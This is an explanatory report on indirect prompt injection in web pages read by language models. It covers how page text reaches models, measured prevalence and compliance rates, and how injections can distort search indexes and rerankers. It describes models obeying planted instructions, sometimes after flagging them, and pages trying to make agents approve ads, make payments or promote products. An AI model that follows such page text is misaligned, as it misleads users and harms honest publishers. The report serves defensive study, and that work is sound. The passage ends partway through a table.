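# Prompt injection in web pages read by language models, and whether publisher-declared metadata avoids it

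## What is prompt injection, and how does text on a web page reach a language model?

Prompt injection is a weakness in software that uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search. It happens when a model treats text it was given to process as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in content that the system fetches, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the user may never see it.

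Indirect prompt injection matters for the web because search engines, indexes (stored collections of records about pages) and research agents (programs that search and read on someone's behalf) increasingly use language models to read pages. Anyone who can add text to a page can therefore get that text to the model. One proposed remedy is for these systems to rely more on facts that a site declares about its own pages in machine-readable form, and to read less of the page. How much that could help depends on how page text reaches the model and why the model would follow instructions in it.

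The example used throughout is an invented page on which an online shop sells an electric kettle. Visitors see a photograph, a description, a price of £40, customer reviews and an advertisement for something else. The page's code also contains a block of JSON-LD that visitors don't see. JSON-LD is a format for stating facts to machines, and this block gives the kettle's name, price and stock status as labelled values. The publisher, meaning whoever operates the site and controls its code, wrote most of the page but not the reviews. One reviewer has included an injected instruction, a passage telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend this kettle above its competitors.

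Mixed authorship of this kind is common. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a study of how to protect agents that operate web browsers, divides page content by origin into the developer's own content, user contributions, listings from hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external content such as advertisements. Across about 1,500 of the most visited sites, Villa and Tan sampled more than 90,000 pieces of content that someone other than the developer could have written.

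### From fetch to answer

Suppose an index keeps a short record of each product page it covers, with a name, a price and a two-sentence summary. A series of steps, called the pipeline, turns the kettle page into one of these records.

A program first requests the page from the shop's server, which sends back a response. The response has headers, which are short technical lines that a browser does not display, and a body of HTML, the markup a browser uses to draw the page. The HTML of a shop page contains menus, scripts, style rules and tracking code as well as sentences, so most pipelines convert it before passing it to a model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) compares four page representations in common use. Plain text is what remains after a program strips the markup. HTML content keeps the tags, scripts and comments. A raw response also keeps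 the headers. A snapshot comes from a browser that has rendered the page, and preserves some of the page's structure.

Next the pipeline builds a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. It combines the operator's instructions (here, to extract a name and a price and write a summary) with the kettle page. The model then generates output, which the pipeline either stores as a record or shows to a user as an answer. If the reviewer's passage distorts a chatbot's answer, it affects one person, but a distorted record stays in the index and reaches everyone whose search retrieves it.

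Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes a similar commercial pipeline, in which the model decides when to fetch a page, Anthropic's servers retrieve its full text, and PDFs go through automatic text extraction. The steps between retrieval and the main model's input differ between products, even those from one company. A tester who publishes as rhyannonjoy found that this tool places the fetched content straight into the main model's input, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a separate model summarise the page first. Summarising shortens what the main model reads but doesn't remove the exposure to prompt injection, since the summarising model has to read the page too.

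### One sequence of tokens

Software combines the operator's instructions and the kettle page into one prompt and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes the tokens as one long sequence and predicts what should follow. It produces the summary the operator requested because it has learned to continue such text by complying. The reviewer's passage, a few hundred tokens later, is the same kind of text, so the model may comply with that too.

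In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He popularised the term, but the company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI that May under the name "command injection", as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining prompt injection*.

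SQL is the language programs use to query databases. When a visitor searches an online shop for a word, the shop's software sends its database a command to find products with that name. If a careless programmer builds the command by pasting in the visitor's words, a visitor who knows SQL's punctuation can type something that ends the search term and adds a command of their own. The database will run that command, even if it deletes the whole product table.

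Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer writes the command with a gap, as in `select * from products where name = ?`, and sends the visitor's words to the database separately. The database uses those words only as a value to look up, so they can't become part of the command, whatever they contain.

Willison hoped that model providers would offer the same arrangement, with one slot for instructions and others for named blocks of data. One GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but it was still open to injection through the input. By April 2023, he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. Within a week of making the analogy, he had already written in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to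 reliably beat prompt injection.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the analogy fails. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or labelling the fetched text, adds a distinction between instructions and data that is not built into the technology. He therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its powers.

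The sequence a current model receives does contain labels, called role tags, which separate the operator's text, the user's text, the model's own earlier output and the results of tools. A fetched web page normally arrives under the tool tag, which marks it as material to use and never to obey. The problem is how much these tags affect the model's behavior. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies this by examining the internals of models.

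The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and found that the style of the text affected the classifier's results more than the tags did. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all the tags removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

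The same measure correlated with success in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted instructions. The attempts worked 2% of the time when the model was least confused about the source and 70% when it was most confused. However, well-written attacks might both confuse the model more and succeed more often. A further experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning, then had it reworded to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. The rewording reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

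This evidence suggests that language models separate instructions from fetched text, but not reliably. Models learn to give fetched text less authority and often do so, but this tendency is statistical, and a model can still follow a passage that sounds as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. A parameterised query doesn't fail this way, because the database handles a value the same way however it is worded.

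### The indirect form

In most early demonstrations, people typed the instructions into the model themselves, which limited the harm. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that a model with access to search results takes in text from strangers. An attacker without access to the system can therefore put instructions on a page that it is likely to retrieve, and can use ordinary search-engine optimisation to make retrieval more likely. At the time, Microsoft's Edge browser offered a Bing Chat sidebar that could read the page a user had open. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page affected the sidebar's behaviour even when the user couldn't see them. They warned that such a system could misreport documents, hide particular sources or insert undisclosed advertising while sounding confident and neutral.

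The attacker doesn't have to break into the kettle shop's website. Villa and Tan compare the attack with cross-site scripting, an old technique in which someone plants a harmful script on an innocent website and other visitors' browsers run it. Websites defend themselves by removing or neutralising anything that looks like code before they publish a comment. That filter doesn't stop the reviewer's passage, which is plain English. The shop can block script tags because reviews don't need them, but it can't reasonably block sentences that make recommendations.

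### What the visitor sees and what the model receives

A shopper or a moderator could notice the reviewer's passage because it is visible, but a good deal of text on the web reaches models without appearing on a screen. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this by publishing an imitation council page about bin collections and planting six instructions in it. Five were hidden from visitors in an HTML comment, a block switched off by the page's styling, white letters on a white background, the alternative text of an image, and an element one pixel across. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

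Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. The text extractor discarded only the comment and the image's alternative text. An extractor collects the text between HTML tags but does not apply CSS, the separate language that controls colour, size and whether a block appears at all, so it keeps white text like any other. Anyone looking at the page saw that the bin subscription cost £52, while the model received the same price and, a few lines down, an instruction to say that it was free.

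Saxton put the question in three ways, and each time his models answered correctly, listed the four injected instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. He cautions that a refusal the model chooses is "a behaviour, not a control". The trial was also small, covered only one household's system and used fairly blatant instructions.

Which parts of the kettle page remain depends on the tool used to extract its text. Beautiful Soup, a Python library that many developers use for this job, has generally not counted the contents of script tags as text since version 4.9.0, according to its documentation. JSON-LD sits inside a script tag, so the shop's declared facts are usually lost at this step. The library's maintainer wrote in a Launchpad bug report that its text function, though "a bit of a blunt instrument", also filters out comments.

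Browsers offer two other ways to get a page's text, and the *Node* entry in MDN, a reference work for web developers, warns against confusing them. The property `textContent` returns the text of every element, including scripts and elements the page doesn't display. The property `innerText` takes styling into account and skips hidden elements. To do this, the browser has to work out the page's layout, which MDN says takes a lot of computation. That is a reason to use `textContent` for a large index. `innerText` can still return text that a person can't see, such as white letters on a white background, because the browser counts it as displayed.

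| Part of the kettle page | Visitor | Beautiful Soup text | `textContent` | `innerText` | HTML source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible price and reviews | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Block that styling switches off | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| White text on white | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HTML comment | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Alternative text of an image | no | no | no | no | yes |
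| JSON-LD block | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Converting a page to plain text also removes cues that could expose an injection. A model that receives the HTML can, in principle, notice that a passage is hidden by its styling, which is a fair sign that something is wrong. In plain text, the same passage looks like any other sentence on the page. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injected instructions more often in plain text than in the three fuller representations, and they attribute the difference to these lost cues. But HTML and raw responses are so long that some models fail to produce a usable answer, and they can contain injected instructions in places that plain text would have dropped, including comments and custom headers.

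Hiding text is mainly a publisher's technique because it requires control of the page's code. A reviewer on a well-run site can usually add only visible text, but extraction tools tend to keep visible text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a related case, the collection of web text for training models. It reports that user comments are generally in the HTML the server first sends, so a browser doesn't need to run scripts to load them. In a sandbox test that replaced existing comments with planted ones, about 72% of the planted comments remained after extraction with Resiliparse, a tool that tries to discard menus and other clutter. An extractor in a search pipeline may be set up differently, but one designed to keep a page's main content would probably keep the reviews.

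### Instructions and claims

A second dishonest reviewer on the kettle page might falsely write that the kettle won a national safety award, without addressing a machine or giving any instructions. This is a planted claim, a false or promotional statement placed so that a model will repeat it. Planted claims and injected instructions can have the same result. On his bin page, Saxton planted an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free. If he had simply written that the subscription was free, the model might have told the user the same falsehood without any injected instruction.

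A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore the first reviewer's instruction, but it would still read the second reviewer's award as a fact about the kettle, because its job is to read the page for facts. Villa and Tan leave fake reviews out of their defence for this reason and call them a platform moderation problem older than web agents. Some real pages combine a planted claim with an injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found a template, repeated across 540 pages of a single site, with a claim that the page was the authoritative source on its topic and an instruction to the reading model to distrust every other source. A filter that caught the instruction could still let the claim through.

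Declared metadata can let an index avoid using a page's running text. It consists of machine-readable statements that a publisher makes about its own page, in tags, headers, separate files or structured data, which is a set of named properties with values. The kettle's JSON-LD block is structured data, and its property names come from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that lets any index identify the price. An index could take £40 from that block with ordinary code and never show a model the reviews. Some of the block's fields are typed, so code can check that a price is a number and that a stock status comes from a fixed list. Others, such as the product's name and description, are free-text fields, which accept any wording the publisher chooses.

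## How common are injected instructions on the web, and how often do models follow them?

Whether an index should omit a page's running text depends partly on how often web pages contain injected instructions and how often models follow them. Until recently, researchers had mostly tested their own attacks on pages they had built. In a paper published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion real web addresses for injected instructions and tested how 13 models responded to the injections from that search.

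### Counting injections

The pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of crawled web pages. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 snapshot, covering 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a trained detector over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases. They gathered known wordings, such as ways of telling a model to disregard its previous instructions, from earlier research, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 variants.

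The search produced 27,860 matches, and more than half of them were false alarms. Tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases without addressing a model. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and position, opened representative pages in a browser, and kept a match only if it worked as an instruction to a model. Google's threat intelligence researchers published a similar search of Common Crawl in the same month. Most of their early matches were also harmless, and they used Gemini to sort the candidates before people checked them.

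After this sorting, Khodayari and colleagues had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Out of 1.2 billion pages, that is about 8 affected pages per million. At that rate, an index of 100 million randomly chosen pages would contain about 800 affected pages, and a research agent that fetched 20,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every six days.

The study's larger total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts should not go into this calculation. It includes results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that find internet-connected machines by scanning numerical addresses instead of following links. The researchers searched both only for pages that matched one of their phrases, so nearly every result was a genuine injection. These results help describe injections, but they don't show how rare they are. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections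 Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a critique of the study, calculates that dividing all 2,042 hosts by the number of hosts in Common Crawl would overstate the host rate about sevenfold.

Even the proper base rate averages over a very uneven distribution. The 9,676 pages average 34 per affected host, and 54 templates account for 95% of the combined set. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the hosts in the combined set. A header called X-LLM appears on 1,017 hosts, with almost the same numbers of injections and pages as the template. The two are probably the same thing, perhaps one piece of software or one configuration that many operators copied. If its author removed it, the number of affected hosts would fall by half.

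The rate also varies with a site's popularity and industry. Khodayari and colleagues found the lowest rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp rise beyond the 100,000th. Shopping sites, job boards, web hosts and phone companies had raised rates, even among some of the more popular domains, while banks and airlines had comparatively low rates. An index of shops, such as the one that covers the kettle page, should therefore contain somewhat more than 8 pages with injected instructions per million.

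### Who writes them, and why

In Common Crawl, 9,731 of the 12,075 injections (80.6%) were in text that the site's operator controls. Another 2,124 were in material that a platform hosts for other people, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and these came from only 25 hosts. The remaining 220 were in comments and other user contributions, like the kettle reviewer's passage. They appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in ten million. That rate is probably too low for the web as a whole, because Common Crawl doesn't go behind logins and contains little social media, where users write a great deal.

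These categories record where the text was on the page, which doesn't always show who put it there. As trackr.live points out, a compromised site, a plugin or an advertising script can also place text in the operator's part of a page.

To work out what the injections were for, two researchers read clusters of similar prompts from the combined set and gave each cluster one or more aims. The resulting figures overlap:

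| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system that reads the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive prompts ask for junk, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as an offensive aim, but their host counts suggest that much of it comes from publishers defending their content. Disruptive prompts appear on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and protective ones on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts have both. Since 1,389 hosts have only one injection, at least 964 hosts must have a single injection with both aims. One example in the study asks for random numbers and then declares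 that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property to the public domain.

Publishers who want to keep AI systems away conventionally use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to avoid some or all of a site. Agents built on language models don't consistently respect these requests, and some publishers have turned to injections instead. The mildest assert copyright or tell an AI system to leave. Others are meant to detect AI systems. For instance, an employer may add an instruction to a job application form telling any AI system to include a particular phrase in its answer, so that the employer can recognise automated applications. Honeypots instruct an agent to do something revealing, such as contacting an address that a human visitor would have no reason to open. Google found a harsher deterrent, an injection that sends AI readers to a second page, which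 streams endless text and might waste their resources or make them time out.

For an index, a deterrent mainly spoils the record of the page that contains it, which may suit the publisher. Promotional injections are more troublesome because they can push a page ahead of honest competitors. The study found 1,040 that promote content or a product, 542 that demand a citation, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that recommend a job candidate, with some counted in more than one category. They appeared on 1,257 pages in total, which would be only about one page per million even if all of those pages had come from Common Crawl.

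Google's researchers saw a similar mix of pranks, deterrents, self-promotion and a few malicious prompts. They also describe prompts in which a site's author asks AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, a benign type that the other study doesn't categorise separately. Some promotional prompts were more elaborate than the rest, and one looked as though an automated search-optimisation tool had generated it.

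### Where the instructions sit

Only a small part of this text was normally visible to visitors. Khodayari and colleagues recorded which part of the server's response contained each injection. These parts included the structured data, meta tags and titles in which publishers declare metadata.

| Carrier | Injections | Share of combined set | Drawn by a browser on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% | no |
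| HTML elements | 4,608 | 29.9% | usually, unless styling hides them |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13.0% | no |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4.4% | no |
| Meta tags | 213 | 1.4% | no |
| Page titles | 8 | 0.1% | no |

Headers were the most common location for injections partly because of how the researchers collected and checked the data. They counted every matching header as a genuine injection without individual review, reasoning that such phrases have no place in standard web protocols. That assumption is reasonable, but as trackr.live objects, it meant the largest group was checked least. Including results from Censys and Shodan also raised the proportion found in headers. Headers held 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl (about 45%) and, by subtraction, about 75% of those from the other two services.

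*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a later report for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Almost all of these headers harmlessly pointed to another resource, such as a file that describes the site for language models. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues could have found header injections on at most 179 Common Crawl hosts, in a sample more than five times as large, so the two scans broadly agree.

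Andrews also found two sites that used header names to complain about AI. Those headers contained strings named after Anthropic's test triggers. Another site used its error pages to warn off AI agents that were trying to hack it. A further 1,709 sites had headers that matched her AI-related keywords but were not addressed to AI systems. A detector that checked only names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them, so operators shouldn't filter headers by name alone.

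An injection in a header can affect a model only if the pipeline passes headers on, and many pipelines don't. A pipeline that extracts plain text will normally drop comments and structured data as well, leaving mainly the text in HTML elements, which makes up under a third of the combined set. An index of plain text is therefore exposed to fewer than 8 affected pages per million, although the published figures don't allow an exact rate.

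About 70% of the injections are in headers, comments, structured data and meta tags, which browsers never display on the page, or in titles. Most of the injections in HTML elements were also hidden. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages with these injections in an automated browser in January 2026, they classed 2,703 of the 4,608 injections as concealed and only 236 as visible. Another 1,583 were no longer there, and the rest were on pages that would not load. The most common way to hide text was to give it a colour close to its background.

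The number of concealed injections may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility standard for small text, but people can read plenty of pale grey text that fails this standard. They also counted 1,802 injections outside the visible part of the browser window, some of which might appear when a visitor scrolls. The general finding would hold under a stricter test, since headers and code alone make up most of the set. Concealment makes visitors and moderators less likely to report injections. It is a worse problem for a pipeline that extracts plain text, because extractors keep most text hidden by styling, as Saxton's bin page showed.

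Many of the injections were old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from the right period, 93.1% already had an injection three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. A single snapshot is more likely to catch long-lived text than short-lived text, so these percentages overstate how long a newly written injection will last. In the January check, by contrast, about a third of the injections in HTML elements had disappeared after roughly three months. Expired job listings and edited forms explain some of this, and some sites may have served the automated browser a different page.

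### How often models comply

To measure the effect on models, Khodayari and colleagues picked one page for each distinct prompt and drew 100 of these pages at random. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in each of the four page representations, which made 5,200 trials. They read every response to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead of summarising, and whether it had pointed out the injection.

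Models complied in about 1.6% of all trials, but the rate depended heavily on how the page was represented. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two and leaves out trials in which the model gave no usable answer.

| Page representation | Complied | Failed | Complied, excluding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML content | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
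| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers attribute the high figure for plain text to conversion, which removes cues such as a style rule that hides the passage. A snapshot keeps some of these cues because it records what is visible on the page and what a visitor can interact with.

The failures make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. A page with all its code can exceed a model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. A model that can't process the page can't follow the injection or write the summary. Khodayari and colleagues count such a trial as one in which the attack had no effect, so they warn against reading the low rates as resistance.

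Failed trials account for only part of the gap, however. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%. They weren't a random sample, since small models struggled most with long inputs and were also the most compliant. But even if models had complied in 8% of the failed trials, the rate at which small models complied on plain text, the overall rate would be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still well below 3.9%. The lost cues are a plausible reason for the rest of the gap. An injected sentence may also have less influence when thousands of lines of code surround it, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

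The plain-text rate may itself understate how often models follow injections they receive. The researchers produced the plain text with Beautiful Soup, which leaves out headers, comments and scripts. If some of the 100 sampled injections were in those places, the model could not have followed them in the plain-text trials because it never received them.

Small models were the most susceptible. The three with 8 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size) complied in 4.2% of all trials and 8.0% of those with plain text. Medium-sized models complied in 0.6% of all trials, large ones in 1.2%, and the two closed models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in 0.6%. These last three rates come from 12, 14 and 5 successful injections, too few to show that medium models are safer than large ones. The gap between small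 models and the rest is much clearer, and it matters for indexes because an operator with hundreds of millions of pages to summarise has a strong reason to use a small, cheap model. A related worry, raised on trackr.live, is that when a small model summarises pages for a larger one, the larger model receives text that seems to come from inside the system. Khodayari and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

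The closed models pointed out the injections in only 25.1% of trials, and the small models in only 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German as instructed. An operator therefore can't assume that a summary containing a warning is safe.

The operator's prompt can greatly affect whether a model follows injected instructions. Andrews put instructions in a site's headers as a test and sent three Claude models to the site through Claude Code. Routine tasks, such as checking whether the site was up, brought the headers into the models' input, but by default the models didn't act on them. When a user asked them to do as the site directed, they followed the header instructions in seven of nine runs. The test was small, but it suggests that a careless prompt can give a web page authority the operator never intended.

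The base rate and the compliance rate together give a rough estimate of the accidental damage to an index. Of 100 million random pages, about 800 would contain a recognisable injection. If a model read them all as plain text and complied 3.9% of the time, about 30 records would be wrong, or about 65 with a small model. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the experiment weighted every distinct prompt equally, whereas on the web the most common template appears thousands of times and many others appear once.

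### What the counts miss

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search for known phrases misses new wording, disguised spellings, instructions inside images and most other languages. The study reports that 99% of the injections it found directly try to replace the model's task, but the researchers had searched largely for phrases that do this. trackr.live argues that the collection therefore leans towards amateurs, and contrasts it with research by Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's data include an attempt to mislead an AI system that reviews advertisements. In those data, 85.2% of the jailbreak methods (ways of getting a model past its restrictions) relied on social engineering, such as a false claim of authority.

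Some publishers also provide an llms.txt file, a short guide to the site written for language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of them. A phrase search flagged ten files as classic prompt injections, and reading them confirmed four, or about 7 per million files. That is close to the rate for web pages, but four cases are too few for a meaningful comparison. The same search found 102 files with promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the publisher's product, and 3,793 with mild steering towards particular pages. Promotional instructions were about 25 times as common as classic injections, and most of them don't need a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, so a search for blatant commands can overlook them. These counts are also lower bounds.

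Cloaking, which means serving machines different content from what human visitors see, could hide further injections from any archive. A site could show an injected instruction only to the AI agents it wants to influence and send Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. Nobody knows how often this happens, but some sites already take the first step, which is checking whether a visitor is an AI bot. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded the result of such a check, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot.

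The counts also come from single points in time, and the number of injected prompts may be growing. Google repeated its search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious prompts, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files, in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google published no estimate of how common these prompts were, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The examples were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google's researchers found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, but expected attacks to increase in scale and sophistication.

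Other reports from 2026 describe attempts to make money from injected instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found pages that instructed AI agents to make a specific PayPal payment or send money to a donation link. The same templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools, although neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Forcepoint's findings don't establish that any agent paid.

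These averages don't measure the risk from a targeted attack. The base rate is for pages chosen at random, but someone who wants to influence answers about electric kettles will write a page that ranks well in searches for them, and a model may then read it whenever anyone asks about kettles. The compliance rate is limited too, because most of the prompts in the experiment were fixed text, often a prank or a protest, not adapted to any particular model or task. An attacker can try many wordings on the target system and publish the one that works. Andrews notes that in Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the product's safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those tests involved a different system and different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with 3.9%, but they are a better guide to what a determined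 attacker might achieve.

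## What can an injected instruction do to an index or a search ranking?

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the model uses the page for. For example, it can make a model that summarizes pages about kettles describe one of them falsely. If the model also ranks the kettles, the instruction can make it move the best one down to tenth place.

### Where a search system uses a model

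A search system can use a language model at crawl time, when it builds its record of a page, or at query time, perhaps weeks later, when it ranks the matching pages or writes an answer from them. Unit 42 lists search engines and automated crawlers among the systems that now read web content with language models. The table lists the jobs a model can have in a search system and what a successful injection changes in each.

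| Job | What the injection changes | How long the error lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the page (crawl time) | Whether the page enters the index, and under which topic | Until the system processes the page again | Everyone whose search could return the page |
| Summarise the page (crawl time) | The description in the record | Until the system processes the page again | Everyone who retrieves the record |
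| Extract fields (crawl time) | A price, date or name in the record | Until the system processes the page again | Everyone who retrieves, sorts or filters by that field |
| Rate quality (crawl time) | The page's standing in every search | Until the system rates the page again | Everyone whose search could return the page, and rival publishers |
| Rerank results (query time) | The order of one list | One search, but it can recur | The person searching, and rival publishers |
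| Write the answer (query time) | One answer | One answer, but it can recur | The person who asked |

Suppose the kettle shop deletes the reviewer's passage on Monday. A research agent that fetches the live page on Tuesday gets a clean copy. But an index that stored a distorted summary on Sunday keeps it until the next crawl, and anyone who checks the live page in the meantime won't find what caused the error.

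Storing the result also makes the damage all-or-nothing. Suppose a model follows a particular injection 4% of the time, and 1,000 searches retrieve the page. If the model rereads the page for each search, about 40 searches return a distorted answer. If it reads the page once and stores a summary, there is a 96% chance that no search gets a distorted summary and a 4% chance that all 1,000 do. The average harm is the same, but the index's operator is less likely to notice a problem in advance and has more to repair when one occurs.

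### Models that read one page at a time

The crawl-time jobs usually put one page in each prompt. An injected instruction can then make the model misdescribe that page, but the records of rival kettles don't change because their pages aren't in the prompt.

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested this kind of exposure by building 141 artificial web pages and a second version of each with an instruction hidden in its code. They had two models summarise the pages from the full HTML and the visible text, then checked by hand whether each instruction had affected the summary. The instructions affected 41 of 140 summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 by Google's smaller Gemma 9B (16%). In 17 of Llama's 41 failures, the instruction was in the page's meta description, a free-text field of declared metadata. The test was small, and some of the effects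 were obvious, such as a summary in the voice of a pirate. The rates are still several times the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for real injections in plain text, perhaps because Verma and Yadav wrote their instructions with a summariser in mind.

Misdescribing a single page does more damage when the description decides whether the page passes a check. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 injection attempts telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 believes this was the first report of a real attempt to deceive an AI ad reviewer in this way, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a reviewer in actual use. An index that uses a model to screen pages for spam would face the same problem, because it too relies on a single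 verdict that the page's author wants to change.

Of the injections in Unit 42's data, 9.5% aimed to get past content moderation and 8.1% aimed to raise a site in search results or recommendations. One site in the second group impersonated a well-known betting company. Visible text in its footer, much of it a planted claim, presented the site as the company's official one and the only trusted source.

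### Ten pages and four ranking methods

Reranking is different because the model's task is to compare pages. Suppose a keyword search for an electric kettle returns ten candidate pages, and the shop's page, with the injected instruction in its reviews, should rank tenth. Suppose also that the instruction works every time the model reads it. How far the page rises, and what happens to the other nine, depends on how the system prompts the model. Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues describe four common methods in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025).

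In pointwise ranking, the model reads one page per prompt and judges whether it answers the search. Ordinary code then sorts the ten pages by score. The injected instruction appears in one of the ten prompts and can raise only the kettle page's score. If the page takes first place, each rival drops by one position, but the rivals keep their scores and relative order.

In pairwise ranking, the model reads two pages and picks the better one. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that compares every pair twice, swapping the order the second time because models can favour a page for its position. A page gets one point if it wins both times, and half a point if the two results conflict. Ranking ten pages this way takes 90 prompts, two for each of the 45 pairs, and the kettle page appears in 18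 of those prompts.

Without an injection, and with consistent verdicts, the nine rivals score 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, and the kettle page scores 0. If the injection makes the kettle page win all 18 of its comparisons, the page scores 9 and moves to first, and every rival loses one point. The rivals stay in the right order because the other 72 prompts never contained the instruction. If the injection works in only one of the two orders for each pair, the kettle page scores 4.5 and ties for fifth. Comparing each pair in both orders therefore limits the damage from an injection that depends on position.

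Setwise ranking puts a small group of pages in each prompt and asks the model for the best one, and a sorting program combines the choices. With groups of four, the program can start at the bottom of the list, compare the pages in places seven to ten, move the winner up to seventh, and then do the same for places four to seven and one to four. The kettle page can therefore move from tenth to first if its injection succeeds in three prompts, compared with 18 for a perfect pairwise score. Once the program has put the kettle page first, it sorts the other nine without it.

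Listwise ranking puts many pages in one prompt, and the model writes out the whole order. All ten kettle pages fit in a single prompt, so the injected instruction appears alongside every rival and could lead the model to put the best one last. The model's single reply decides all ten positions, so no other prompt would correct the result. For longer lists, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) describes a sliding window, which ranks a group of pages at the bottom of the list and then moves up in overlapping steps. A page ranked near the top of one window can move into the next, where the model ranks it against new rivals.

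| Method | Prompts for ten pages | Prompts with the injected page | What one misled reply can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10 | 1 | The injected page's own score |
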